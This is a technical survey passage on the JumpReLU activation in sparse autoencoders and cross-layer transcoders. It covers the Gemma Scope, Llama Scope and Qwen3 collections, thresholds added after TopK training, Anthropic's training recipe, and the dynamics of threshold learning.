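Training SAEs for every layer of a language model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers download them from open collections. Whoever builds a collection therefore chooses the activation function for many later studies. Google DeepMind chose JumpReLU for the first large collection, Gemma Scope, weeks after publishing the method. Other groups have trained SAEs with TopK or BatchTopK and added a fixed threshold afterwards, which produces the same activation function.

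### Gemma Scope

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for three layers of the 27B model. At each layer of the two smaller models, they trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention heads, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP.

Every site in the 2B model has SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and every site in the 9B model has SAEs with about 16,000 and 131,000. The two models have 26 and 42 layers, which gives 408 combinations of layer, site and width. For each combination the team released several SAEs with different L0 values, for a total of more than 2,000. A few layers also have much wider SAEs, with up to about a million latents. The team trained the narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens, the widest on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. The project used over a fifth of the compute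 used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk.

According to its report, Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU because this activation had a slightly better sparsity–fidelity frontier than the alternatives and, unlike TopK, lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

All the SAEs use a bandwidth of 0.001. In the team's tests, a wider bandwidth gave sparse SAEs with worse reconstructions. When the bandwidth was too narrow, the thresholds didn't train, so the SAEs never became sparse.

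As in *Jumping Ahead*, the team divided each site's activations by a constant C before training to put them on the same scale. Afterwards, they folded C into the SAE's parameters so that users could feed in raw activations. This multiplies every threshold by C. If C is 100, a threshold of 0.05 during training becomes 5 in the published SAE. Thresholds from different layers therefore have to be divided by their own C before they are compared, or the comparison will mostly reflect how large each layer's activations are.

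The team's evaluations cover several practical questions:

- At the same L0, wider SAEs reconstructed better.
- SAEs on the residual stream raised the model's loss more than those on MLP or attention outputs, even though they missed a similar share of the variance. The team's explanation is that a single MLP or attention output is only a small part of the residual stream, so errors in it matter less.
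- SAEs did best on mathematics problems and worst on a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, probably because their training text was mostly English.
- SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B also worked on its chat version. They raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat version itself.

Every SAE in the collection uses JumpReLU, so these results don't show whether it was the right choice. The team also trained JumpReLU transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, for the 2B model. At the same L0, these raised the loss more than the SAEs on MLP outputs did, whereas an earlier study of GPT-2 Small had found the opposite. The team suggests that JumpReLU may help SAEs more than transcoders, that transcoders may work less well on larger or more modern models, that one of the two studies may contain an implementation error, or that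 other training details may be responsible. They did not test these explanations.

### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released a second collection, for the Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. The standard widths are about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. Four layers of each model have a wider choice of widths and L0 values.

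The collection also includes networks that span several layers. Crosscoders use one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of four layers, and cross-layer transcoders, available for the two smallest models, similarly reconstruct MLP outputs. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, everything in the release uses JumpReLU. The loss and the training changed more than the activation function did.

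| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | λ times L0 | Quadratic penalty around a target L0, plus a penalty on latents that fire often |
| Reconstruction loss | Whole dictionary | A version of the Matryoshka loss, with nested parts of the dictionary |
| Steps before λ reaches full strength | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| SAEs for chat models | Three layers of the 9B model, trained on ordinary documents in chat format | A version of every SAE, fine-tuned on the model's replies to users |
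| Starting threshold and bandwidth | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The new sparsity penalty aims at a chosen L0, which *Jumping Ahead* had proposed as an option. Writing L* for the target, it is

λ (2/L*) (L0 − L*)²

Its derivative with respect to L0 is 4λ(L0/L* − 1), so the pressure on each active latent depends only on L0's relative distance from the target. When L0 is 25% over the target, one more active latent adds about λ to the loss, whether the target is 10 or 100. With the earlier version, λ(L0/L* − 1)², the pressure at the same relative overshoot would be ten times smaller for a target of 100 than for a target of 10. The new form should therefore make it easier to use the same λ for the whole collection, whose targets run from 10 to 150.

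The paper says the factor 2/L* is meant to match the pressure of the ordinary penalty when L0 is about twice the target. The formula as printed gives four times that pressure, which matters only to someone copying λ from one penalty to the other.

McDougall and colleagues used JumpReLU for the same reason given in the first report, that its frontier is slightly better. They add that its substitute gradients let them penalise individual latents for firing too often. Continuity was also a factor, since they largely kept the first release's training method and adapted its code. They write that they are less excited about research into new SAE architectures, which is consistent with the team's decision earlier that year to give such work lower priority.

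The team briefly fine-tuned a few SAEs with a loss that combines the squared error with a measure of how much the reconstruction changes the language model's next-token predictions. Because the two terms are on different scales, the software continually rescales the second to match the first, and the user sets only their relative weight.

In tests on Gemma 3 1B, wider SAEs and higher L0 values improved reconstruction but had little effect on automated interpretability scores. Because the quadratic penalty, the frequency penalty and the Matryoshka loss were introduced together, the published results don't show how much each contributed.

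### Adding a threshold after training

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no threshold to train, so they don't need the substitute gradients. But they are awkward to use after training, because whether a latent fires depends on more than its own pre-activation.

Suppose K is 2 and a latent has a pre-activation of 0.6 on each of two tokens. On the first token, two other latents have pre-activations of 0.9 and 0.8, so TopK switches the 0.6 latent off. On the second token, the only other positive pre-activation is 0.1, so TopK keeps both latents, even though the one at 0.1 may be noise.

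BatchTopK handles these two tokens better. It keeps the four largest values across both, which are 0.9, 0.8 and the two at 0.6. But the outcome depends on which tokens share a batch. If the second token were paired with one that had four pre-activations of 0.7 or more, the latent would be off.

A fixed threshold of 0.5 gives the same answer as BatchTopK did for the original pair, and it gives that answer in any company. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how to find such a threshold:

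1. Train the SAE to the end with BatchTopK.
2. Run it on a number of batches. In each one, record the smallest positive activation that survives the selection.
3. Average these values to get the threshold θ.
4. From then on, use a JumpReLU with this θ for every latent, and drop the selection.

The encoder and decoder do not change. Each latent's output now depends only on its own pre-activation, so a prompt gives the same result alone as in a batch. A user can also compute a single latent without the rest of the dictionary. However, the latents' encoder directions still overlap, so a feature that activates one latent can raise the pre-activation of another.

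The averaging in step 3 works well if the cutoff barely changes from batch to batch, as should be the case with large batches. For example, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs with K = 32 on batches of 4,096 tokens, so each cutoff is the smallest of about 131,000 surviving activations. The final thresholds were close even between SAEs trained with different random seeds, ranging from 0.783 to 0.787 on one language model and from 0.741 to 0.743 on another.

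The thresholded form matches BatchTopK only on average, although *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which also uses this conversion, calls the two equivalent. After conversion, a batch of unusually rich text will have more than K active latents per token, and a batch of simple text will have fewer. Researchers usually want this, but K no longer fixes the L0 on new text.

### Llama Scope

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to ordinary TopK SAEs. Its 256 networks cover all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Each layer has SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, plus a transcoder, each in two widths of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents.

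In an ordinary TopK SAE, each token has its own cutoff, so there is no shared cutoff to average. He, Shu and colleagues instead choose θ so that K latents fire per token on average over the training text. The paper doesn't give a formula for θ, but this condition suggests one. With K = 50 and 32,768 latents, about 0.15% of all pre-activations must exceed θ.

Combining the methods keeps TopK's convenience of choosing the L0 in advance. With a threshold used afterwards, a latent also no longer stays off just because others on the same token are stronger.

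The TopK selection in Llama Scope ranks latents by activation times the length of their decoder direction, which measures how much each one contributes to the reconstruction. After training, the team rescales every decoder direction to length one and multiplies the latent's encoder by the old length to compensate. An activation of 2 on a direction of length 0.5 becomes an activation of 1 on a direction of length one. All activations are then in the same units, so a single threshold is meaningful across latents.

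The TopK SAEs had an L0 of around 50 on three residual-stream layers, compared with around 150 for standard SAEs, and reconstructed at least as well. GPT-4o scored 128 latents from each SAE on how consistent their meanings were, and the scores did not differ significantly. As in several earlier studies, the scores were based only on the strongest activations, which a threshold hardly affects.

The SAEs had trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, and the team tested them on documents of 8,192 tokens. A fixed threshold lets L0 vary with the text, and the average rose from 50 to 55. The reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. TopK selection would have kept L0 at 50, so the mismatch would have been visible only in the error.

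### What a shared threshold gives up

A converted SAE has the same activation function as a JumpReLU SAE, but all its latents share one threshold, and training never adjusts it. Sharing one threshold brings back part of the problem that separate thresholds were meant to solve.

Suppose the shared threshold is 0.5, but one latent is so noisy that it should stay off for projections below 0.8. Training can achieve this by giving the latent an encoder bias of −0.3, so that a projection of 0.8 produces a pre-activation of 0.5. But the bias also lowers the latent's activation whenever it is on, so a projection of 2 produces an activation of 1.7. In a JumpReLU SAE, the latent could have a threshold of 0.8 and no bias, and the same projection would produce an activation of 2. The shared threshold gives accurate activations only for latents whose best threshold is close to it.

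*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs at a range of L0 values and found that trained thresholds do spread out. The BatchTopK threshold was much higher and fell as L0 rose, as expected, since a lower cutoff lets more latents fire. The JumpReLU thresholds rose with L0 instead, perhaps to offset encoder biases that were also rising. They also varied more from latent to latent. The paper suggests that JumpReLU SAEs seemed to cope better with a high L0 partly because each latent's threshold can settle near the right cutoff for that latent.

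Bussmann and colleagues' comparison gives some support to this idea. They trained both kinds of SAE on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, with K or the matching L0 at 16, 32 and 64. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK had lower squared error and lower delta loss at every level. On Gemma 2 2B, it again had lower squared error at every level, but lower delta loss only at K = 16. Thresholds alone can't easily explain why the two measures differ at higher L0. Each SAE also trained on only a billion tokens, an eighth of the amount usual in Gemma Scope, which may have put the learned thresholds at a disadvantage.

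BatchTopK was consistently better than ordinary TopK on both models. Its number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that opens each text, which carries little information. TopK would have activated all K latents on them.

Bussmann and colleagues prefer BatchTopK to JumpReLU mainly because K sets the sparsity directly. A penalty with a target L0, as in Gemma Scope 2, largely removes that advantage.

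### The Qwen3-Instruct SAEs

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a JumpReLU collection for the chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The team, mostly from Alibaba, trained SAEs on three sites at every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models, and on the residual stream of the first nine layers of the 8B model. They promised to publish the weights in the following months.

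They chose JumpReLU mostly because of Gemma Scope. They cite its report for the claim that JumpReLU is slightly better than Gated and TopK SAEs, and they point to how well that collection has worked in practice. They also mention that the number of active latents can vary. They did not run their own comparison, so their choice is not new evidence for the method.

The settings are close to those of the Google collections, with a bandwidth of 0.001 and a target L0 of 80 or 160. In the 1.7B model, doubling the target barely changed the variance explained but generally lowered the delta loss. At several attention sites, the SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000. The team suspects that the wider dictionaries split stable features into less consistent fragments.

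The Qwen3 SAEs on attention outputs also raised the loss more than those on the residual stream, the reverse of what Lieberum and colleagues found for Gemma Scope. Gemma Scope takes the attention heads' outputs before the final linear map, while the Qwen3 SAEs take them after it. It is unclear whether this difference explains the reversal, because the models and training text differ too.

To show that the latents are useful, the team found one that fires during refusals and added its decoder direction to the model's activations. On a set of unsafe requests, this raised the 4B model's refusal rate from 68.5% to 95%. It also raised refusals of safe requests from 3% to 52%, as the team had expected, because they aimed to make the model refuse everything. Adding a random latent's direction almost eliminated refusals of unsafe requests.

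This is reasonable evidence that the decoder direction is related to refusal. It provides little evidence about JumpReLU, because the researchers choose how strongly to add the direction. Once they have picked the latent, the intervention doesn't use its threshold or activation.

### SAEs for medical text

Most collections are trained on a broad mix of text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue that this leads an SAE to use its latents for common, generic patterns, and that training on a single subject would work better. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width.

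The medical SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance at every L0. They also recovered more of the loss, and a linear model could predict less of their remaining error, which suggests they missed fewer features. Both automated and human evaluations found latents with clear clinical meanings, such as one for infectious mononucleosis.

Both sets of SAEs use JumpReLU with the same bandwidth and learning rate, so the architecture can't explain the gap, which probably comes from the training text. Smith and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on chat data improved their probes. The medical examples also share a fixed format, which may make them easier to reconstruct than ordinary medical writing.

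The medical SAEs trained on only 49 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for Gemma Scope. A threshold gets a gradient only when a pre-activation falls close to it, so the amount of training signal depends on how often the feature occurs as well as on the size of the dataset. Medical features are much more common in medical text, so for some of them a small medical dataset can provide as much signal as a very large general one. For example, a feature active on one token in 100,000 of general text would occur 80,000 times in 8 billion tokens. If it were active on one token in 500 of the medical data, it would occur 98,000 times in 49 million.

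## How do cross-layer transcoders use JumpReLU?

Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), published in March 2025, use JumpReLU latents to explain how a model computes one feature from another. A sparse autoencoder can find the features present at one point in a model, but it doesn't explain how they are computed. In a CLT, a latent's activation also sets the strength of its links to later latents, so an activation of the wrong size gives those links the wrong strength in the explanation.

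### From autoencoder to transcoder

It is hard to trace how an SAE latent before an MLP affects one after it, because the effect passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this by training a sparse substitute for the MLP. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output y. Leaving out biases, and writing σ for the activation function,

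a = σ(W_enc x)

ŷ = W_dec a

When transcoders replace the MLPs, a latent in one layer affects a latent in a later layer by writing to the residual stream along its decoder direction. The later latent reads from the stream along its encoder direction, with no neurons in between. On language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

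Separate transcoders for each layer work badly when a model strengthens the same feature over several layers, as models often do, because each transcoder needs its own latent for that feature. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for which per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents.

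Their cross-layer transcoder lets one latent do all of this work. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps rebuild the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) a^1 + W_dec^(2→ℓ) a^2 + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) a^ℓ

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ is the list of latent activations there, and ŷ^ℓ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. Each latent has one encoder direction and a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to. In a three-layer model, a latent in layer 1 has three decoder directions and a latent in layer 3 has one. On the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT replaced the whole chain with latents in layer 1.

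The extra decoders are expensive. A 16-layer model needs 16 encoder matrices and 136 decoder matrices, whereas per-layer transcoders would need 16 of each.

### Activations become edge weights

Ameisen and colleagues replace all of a model's MLPs with a trained CLT and call the result a replacement model. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so to study a particular prompt, they add the missing part of each MLP output back in as an error term. They also hold constant the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the numbers the model divides by to normalise its activations. The corrected model gives exactly the original output, and each latent's pre-activation is a weighted sum of earlier activations and error terms.

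An attribution graph is a map of these sums. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. The edge from a source latent s to a target latent t has the weight

A = a_s · w

where a_s is the source's activation and w is how much one unit of it adds to the target's pre-activation. Adding up all the edges into a latent gives its pre-activation.

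Shrinkage would therefore distort the graph. Suppose two latents have true activations of 1.0 and 0.25, and w is 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second, so each contributes 0.5 to the target. If an L1 penalty lowers both activations by 0.2, as in the first section's table, the edges become 0.4 and 0.1. The missing 0.5 comes from an uninterpretable error node, and the second latent appears a quarter as important as the first.

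A cross-layer transcoder's decoder directions have no fixed length, so a longer direction can compensate if a feature's activations are always too small by the same proportion. This doesn't work if a fixed amount is subtracted from each activation, because weak activations then lose a larger share of their value than strong ones.

JumpReLU also makes a latent's activation easier to explain. The encoder in *Circuit Tracing* has no bias, so when the latent's incoming edges sum to more than the threshold, its activation equals that sum. A ReLU latent with a negative bias would have an activation lower than the sum of its incoming edges.

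### Anthropic's training recipe

The CLT's loss is the squared reconstruction error, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · aᵢ)

The sum runs over every latent in every layer. ‖W_dec,i‖ is the length of all of latent i's decoder directions concatenated into one vector, so ‖W_dec,i‖ · aᵢ is the total size of the latent's output. Because tanh levels off at 1, every strongly active latent adds about λ to the penalty. The penalty is therefore close to a count of active latents, but it has a nonzero slope.

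Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) gives most of the settings. The team calls them a useful starting point and says it did not test every choice extensively. The recipe uses DeepMind's JumpReLU and straight-through estimator but differs from DeepMind's in most other respects.

| | *Jumping Ahead* | Anthropic's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | λ times L0 | λ times the sum of tanh terms, with c = 4 |
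| Typical length of an activation with n entries | 1 | √n |
| Starting threshold | 0.001 | e^0.1, or about 1.1 |
| Bandwidth | 0.001 | 2 |
| Rise of λ from zero | First 10,000 steps | The whole of training |
| Length of decoder directions | Held at one | Free |
| Extra loss for inactive latents | None | Pre-activation loss |

Even after adjusting for the difference in units, Anthropic's bandwidth is 40 times as wide as DeepMind's for activations with 2,500 entries. At the start of training, any pre-activation between about 0.1 and 2.1 can move the threshold.

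The final value of λ is between 10 and 20. The team sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each token at first, and λ then gradually lowers that number. They think this starting point is important for avoiding dead latents.

The pre-activation loss has the same purpose. A latent that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error unless its pre-activation comes within the window around its threshold. The extra loss provides a gradient on every token where the latent is off:

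λ_P Σ ReLU(θᵢ − hᵢ) · ‖W_dec,i‖

Here hᵢ is the pre-activation. The loss is positive whenever hᵢ is below the threshold θᵢ, so reducing it means raising hᵢ or lowering θᵢ until the latent fires. The coefficient λ_P is only 0.000003 because almost every latent is off on almost every token. If a latent fires on one token in 10,000, the loss acts on it on the other 9,999. Anthropic found the loss extremely helpful in reducing dead latents.

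The update prints this formula with the latent's activation where the pre-activation hᵢ belongs. An inactive latent's activation is zero whatever its pre-activation, so that version would mainly lower thresholds and decoder norms. Later implementations use the pre-activation, which also fits the loss's name, but they differ in other ways. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses a coefficient ten times as large, and *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* leaves out the threshold and the ReLU, so its loss also raises the pre-activations of latents that are already active.

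### Which parameters learn from the jump?

In DeepMind's recipe, only the thresholds get a gradient through the jump, whereas Anthropic reports in its update that it passes the gradient through the straight-through estimator to all of the model's parameters.

To match the threshold's substitute derivative, the pre-activation would need a substitute derivative of θ/ε inside the window, added to its ordinary derivative of 1 for active latents and 0 for inactive ones. The encoder could then learn from tokens on which a useful latent's pre-activation was just below the threshold.

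However, the update's printed equations don't include this term. Their derivative with respect to the pre-activation is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, as in *Jumping Ahead*. Anyone who implements the equations literally will get a windowed gradient only for the thresholds, which contradicts the text.

In either version, the tanh penalty also gives an ordinary gradient to the encoder and decoder of every active latent. This gradient is strong for weak activations and almost zero for strong ones.

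*Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that most people ignored the method because it came without sample code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification. The post recommends the method to anyone who has given up on training JumpReLU SAEs, and says the open-source library SAELens now supports it.

### Does the tanh penalty bring shrinkage back?

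A penalty that grows with activation size can cause shrinkage, and tanh does grow, at least near zero. The one-latent calculation from the first section shows how much this matters. For a feature of strength g and a decoder direction of length one, the loss is

(g − f)² + λ tanh(cf)

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

g − f = (λc/2) · sech²(cf)

The right-hand side is the shrinkage. sech² is the slope of tanh, and it equals 1 at zero and falls quickly towards 0. With λ = 0.1 and c = 4, the shrinkage is almost 0.2 for an activation close to zero, about 0.06 for an activation of 0.3, and less than 0.001 for an activation of 1.

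An L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 has the same slope at zero, so the two are easy to compare.

| True strength g | Activation under L1 (λ = 0.4) | Activation under tanh (λ = 0.1, c = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.00 |

With these values, tanh shrinks the weakest features almost as much as L1 does and leaves strong ones alone.

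Anthropic's settings should cause even less shrinkage, because λ is so much larger. With λ = 10, the penalty for an active latent is about 10, so activating it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 10. That takes a strength of at least √10, or about 3.2, where tanh is so flat that the shift is below a billionth. Any latent weak enough to shrink noticeably would raise the loss if it were active. Since λ starts at zero, some shrinkage is likely early in training, but by the time λ reaches 1, the shift is only about 0.003 for a latent just strong enough to offset its penalty.

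The same result holds for a CLT if f is the total size of what the latent writes to all layers. The calculation still ignores overlap between latents, so measuring the reconstruction bias γ on a trained CLT would be a better test.

Because the penalty levels off, a CLT latent that writes strongly to ten layers incurs about the same penalty as one that writes strongly to a single layer, while ten separate latents incur ten times as much. The penalty therefore favours early latents that write to many layers, whether or not the model computes the feature that way.

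### Results on Anthropic's models

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on 18L, an 18-layer research model, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million latents, with a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% and an L0 of 88. This L0 counts active latents across the CLT's 17 layers, or about five per layer. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million latents, an error of 21.7% and an L0 of 235.

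The researchers tested the replacement model for 18L by comparing its most likely next token with the original model's. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out trivial predictions. The two models agreed on 50% of these prompts. The test is demanding because the replacement model runs without error correction.

Two other scores measure how much of an attribution graph consists of latents rather than errors. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only paths from the prompt to the output that avoid error nodes. On one example prompt, the CLT's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. The CLT's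 paths were also shorter, averaging 2.3 steps on another prompt, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

Shorter paths are easier to read but may be less accurate. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two groups reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT's graph does not show this process. If the original model works this way, the CLT reproduces its output through a different mechanism.

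The researchers changed activations in both the original model and the error-corrected replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. An attribution graph is therefore better treated as a hypothesis to test on the original model.

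These gains come mainly from the cross-layer design and the size of the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues say that the JumpReLU activation with a tanh penalty modestly outperformed the alternatives on error and L0, but that other choices could perform about as well.

### Replications on open models

In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders on GPT-2. The per-layer transcoders had four times as many latents, which made the parameter counts roughly equal. The CLTs generally had better replacement scores at a given L0.

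Among the cross-layer transcoders, JumpReLU performed best, slightly better than ReLU. Both used a tanh penalty and needed careful tuning, because λ, c and the learning rate interact, and a bad combination left many latents dead. TopK was easier to tune but also had dead latents. In per-layer transcoders, TopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well.

The gap between JumpReLU and ReLU may be small because the tanh penalty already removes most of the shrinkage, so JumpReLU only has to correct for the subtraction of the bias. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* (2025) used ReLU for simplicity. Its CLTs still learned interpretable latents for how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number larger than 11.

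Lindsey and colleagues also warn that the pre-activation loss can make a CLT look better than it is by keeping alive latents that contribute little to the computation. A low count of dead latents is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary is good.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released an open library that closely follows Anthropic's recipe, with JumpReLU, a tanh penalty and a pre-activation loss. They trained CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta.

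| | GPT-2 | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents per layer | 24,576 | 65,536 |
| Training tokens | 209 million | 307 million |
| Final L0 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| Variance explained | 75% | 74.6% |
| Time on eight H100 GPUs | 5 hours | 17.6 hours |

The Llama CLT has about 20 billion parameters, roughly twenty times as many as the model it explains. Training it took about 140 GPU-hours. For larger runs, Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 H100-hours for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million latents, and about 3,800 for Gemma 2 9B with 5 million.

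During the GPT-2 run, L0 fell about a thousandfold as λ rose, and the number of dead latents grew. The variance explained peaked early and then declined. Some decline is normal as sparsity increases, but dead latents may have added to it.

Gemma Scope 2 includes ready-made CLTs, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, has announced open CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and a Gemma model.

Researchers have also applied CLTs to image models. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* uses JumpReLU, while *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) uses TopK. The TopK study found that CLTs and per-layer transcoders preserved an image classifier's accuracy about equally well, and that both did worse when they replaced every layer for every part of the image.

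### JumpReLU against TopK in a larger model

*Cross-Layer TopK* reports a much worse result for JumpReLU. It compares four kinds of CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, each with 32,768 latents per layer and 3.2 billion training tokens. Per-Layer TopK keeps 10 latents in each layer. The paper's own method keeps the 360 strongest latents across all layers, so difficult layers can use more of them. Cross-Layer BatchTopK selects latents across both layers and a batch, and uses fixed thresholds after training.

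| CLT | L0 | Variance unexplained | Dead latents | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, with thresholds | 289 | 29.0% | Not reported | 0.578 |

JumpReLU had the highest error despite using the most latents, and two fifths of its dictionary was dead. It still came second on the replacement score, probably because its extra active latents gave the graph more paths that avoid error nodes.

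This experiment tested only part of Anthropic's recipe. The JumpReLU CLT used Anthropic's pre-activation loss but the quadratic sparsity penalty from Gemma Scope 2, with a target L0 of 360. L0 stalled at 452, where the gain in reconstruction balanced the penalty. A larger λ would have brought it closer to the target, but the researchers found that many latents died if L0 fell too quickly. The TopK CLTs also used a different remedy for dead latents, training those latents to reconstruct the remaining error. The result shows that JumpReLU CLTs can be hard to tune at this scale, though a tanh penalty might have done better.

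Unlike Per-Layer TopK, JumpReLU can adapt how many latents are active in each layer, and it did so sensibly. The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct. JumpReLU's average number of active latents ranged from 1.4 in one layer to 28.5 in another, and it peaked in the same layer as Cross-Layer TopK's.

The BatchTopK result shows a risk in adding thresholds after training. The model left 27.0% of the variance unexplained with batch selection but 29.0% with thresholds. Bussmann and colleagues' procedure, described in the previous section, uses one average cutoff for the whole dictionary. Here, each latent had its own threshold, calculated by averaging its smallest surviving activation from each batch where it fired. Batches where a rare latent never fired were left out of the average, so its threshold was too high and it fired too rarely.

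TopK also makes training faster, because the number of active latents is known in advance. A decoder that processes only those latents, together with a better division of work between GPUs, cut the time per step from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds on 128 GPUs. Draye and colleagues' library uses a similar shortcut for JumpReLU, monitoring L0 during training and switching to a sparse decoder once few enough latents are active. But JumpReLU's straight-through estimator also needs gradients for inactive latents close to their thresholds, so the backward pass can't skip every inactive latent. Ameisen and colleagues think those gradients may not be important, but did not test leaving them out.

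## What makes learned thresholds unstable?

The JumpReLU cross-layer transcoder trained on Qwen3-8B-Base missed its target L0 and lost two fifths of its latents. The way thresholds learn helps explain both problems. A threshold gets a gradient only from tokens whose pre-activation falls in a narrow window around it, so it moves slowly when there are few such tokens and stops when there are none.

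### How much signal a threshold gets

The expected number of tokens in a latent's window per batch is

N · ε · p(θ)

where N is the number of tokens in the batch, ε is the bandwidth and p(θ) is the density of the latent's pre-activations at its threshold. With N = 4,096 and ε = 0.001, this is about 4.1 times the density. A latent with a density of 0.01 at its threshold therefore gets 0.041 samples per batch, or one in about 24 batches.

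These samples also push the threshold in opposite directions. For an orthonormal dictionary with an accurate encoder, the best threshold is √λ. If the current threshold is 10% too high, a token just below the threshold pushes it down with a strength of 1.42λ, and a token just above pushes it up with a strength of λ. The two kinds of token are about equally common, so the average push is only 0.21λ downward. The accumulated push takes about 34 samples, or 830 batches, to become as large as its typical random error.

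The Adam optimiser partly compensates for infrequent gradients because it divides each gradient by the root mean square of recent ones. A gradient that arrives once in 24 batches therefore produces a step about five times the usual size, but the threshold still moves at only a fifth of the speed it would have with a sample in every batch. With the learning rate that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used, the threshold would need about 325,000 steps to climb from 0.001 to 0.1, even if every sample pushed it the same way. Their runs of two million steps are long enough for that, but a run of 500 million tokens has only 122,000 steps at this batch size.

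At that learning rate, random error makes the threshold vary by only about 1% around its best value in the idealised case. Scarce samples therefore slow the threshold's learning more than they make it fluctuate.

### The choice of bandwidth

A wider window includes more tokens, but some are too far from the threshold to show the effect of changing it slightly. In the evenly spread case from the earlier section, this makes the threshold too high by about an eighth of the bandwidth. The table assumes a batch of 4,096 tokens, a density of 0.01 across the whole window and a best threshold of 0.2.

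| Bandwidth | Samples per batch | Error in the final threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.013 |

Widening the window tenfold reduces the gradient's random error by a factor of about three but makes the bias ten times as large. The bias can be worse if the density changes within the window, because the side with more tokens then gets too much weight.

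Lieberum and colleagues ran into both limits when they prepared Gemma Scope. Rajamanoharan and colleagues published no results from the search that led them to 0.001.

*SynthSAEBench* used a bandwidth of 1 for its JumpReLU SAEs, after tuning some settings to suit its artificial data. Activations in that data have a typical length of 28, so the bandwidth equals about 0.036 on DeepMind's scale, still 36 times the usual default. These JumpReLU SAEs performed about as well as BatchTopK ones.

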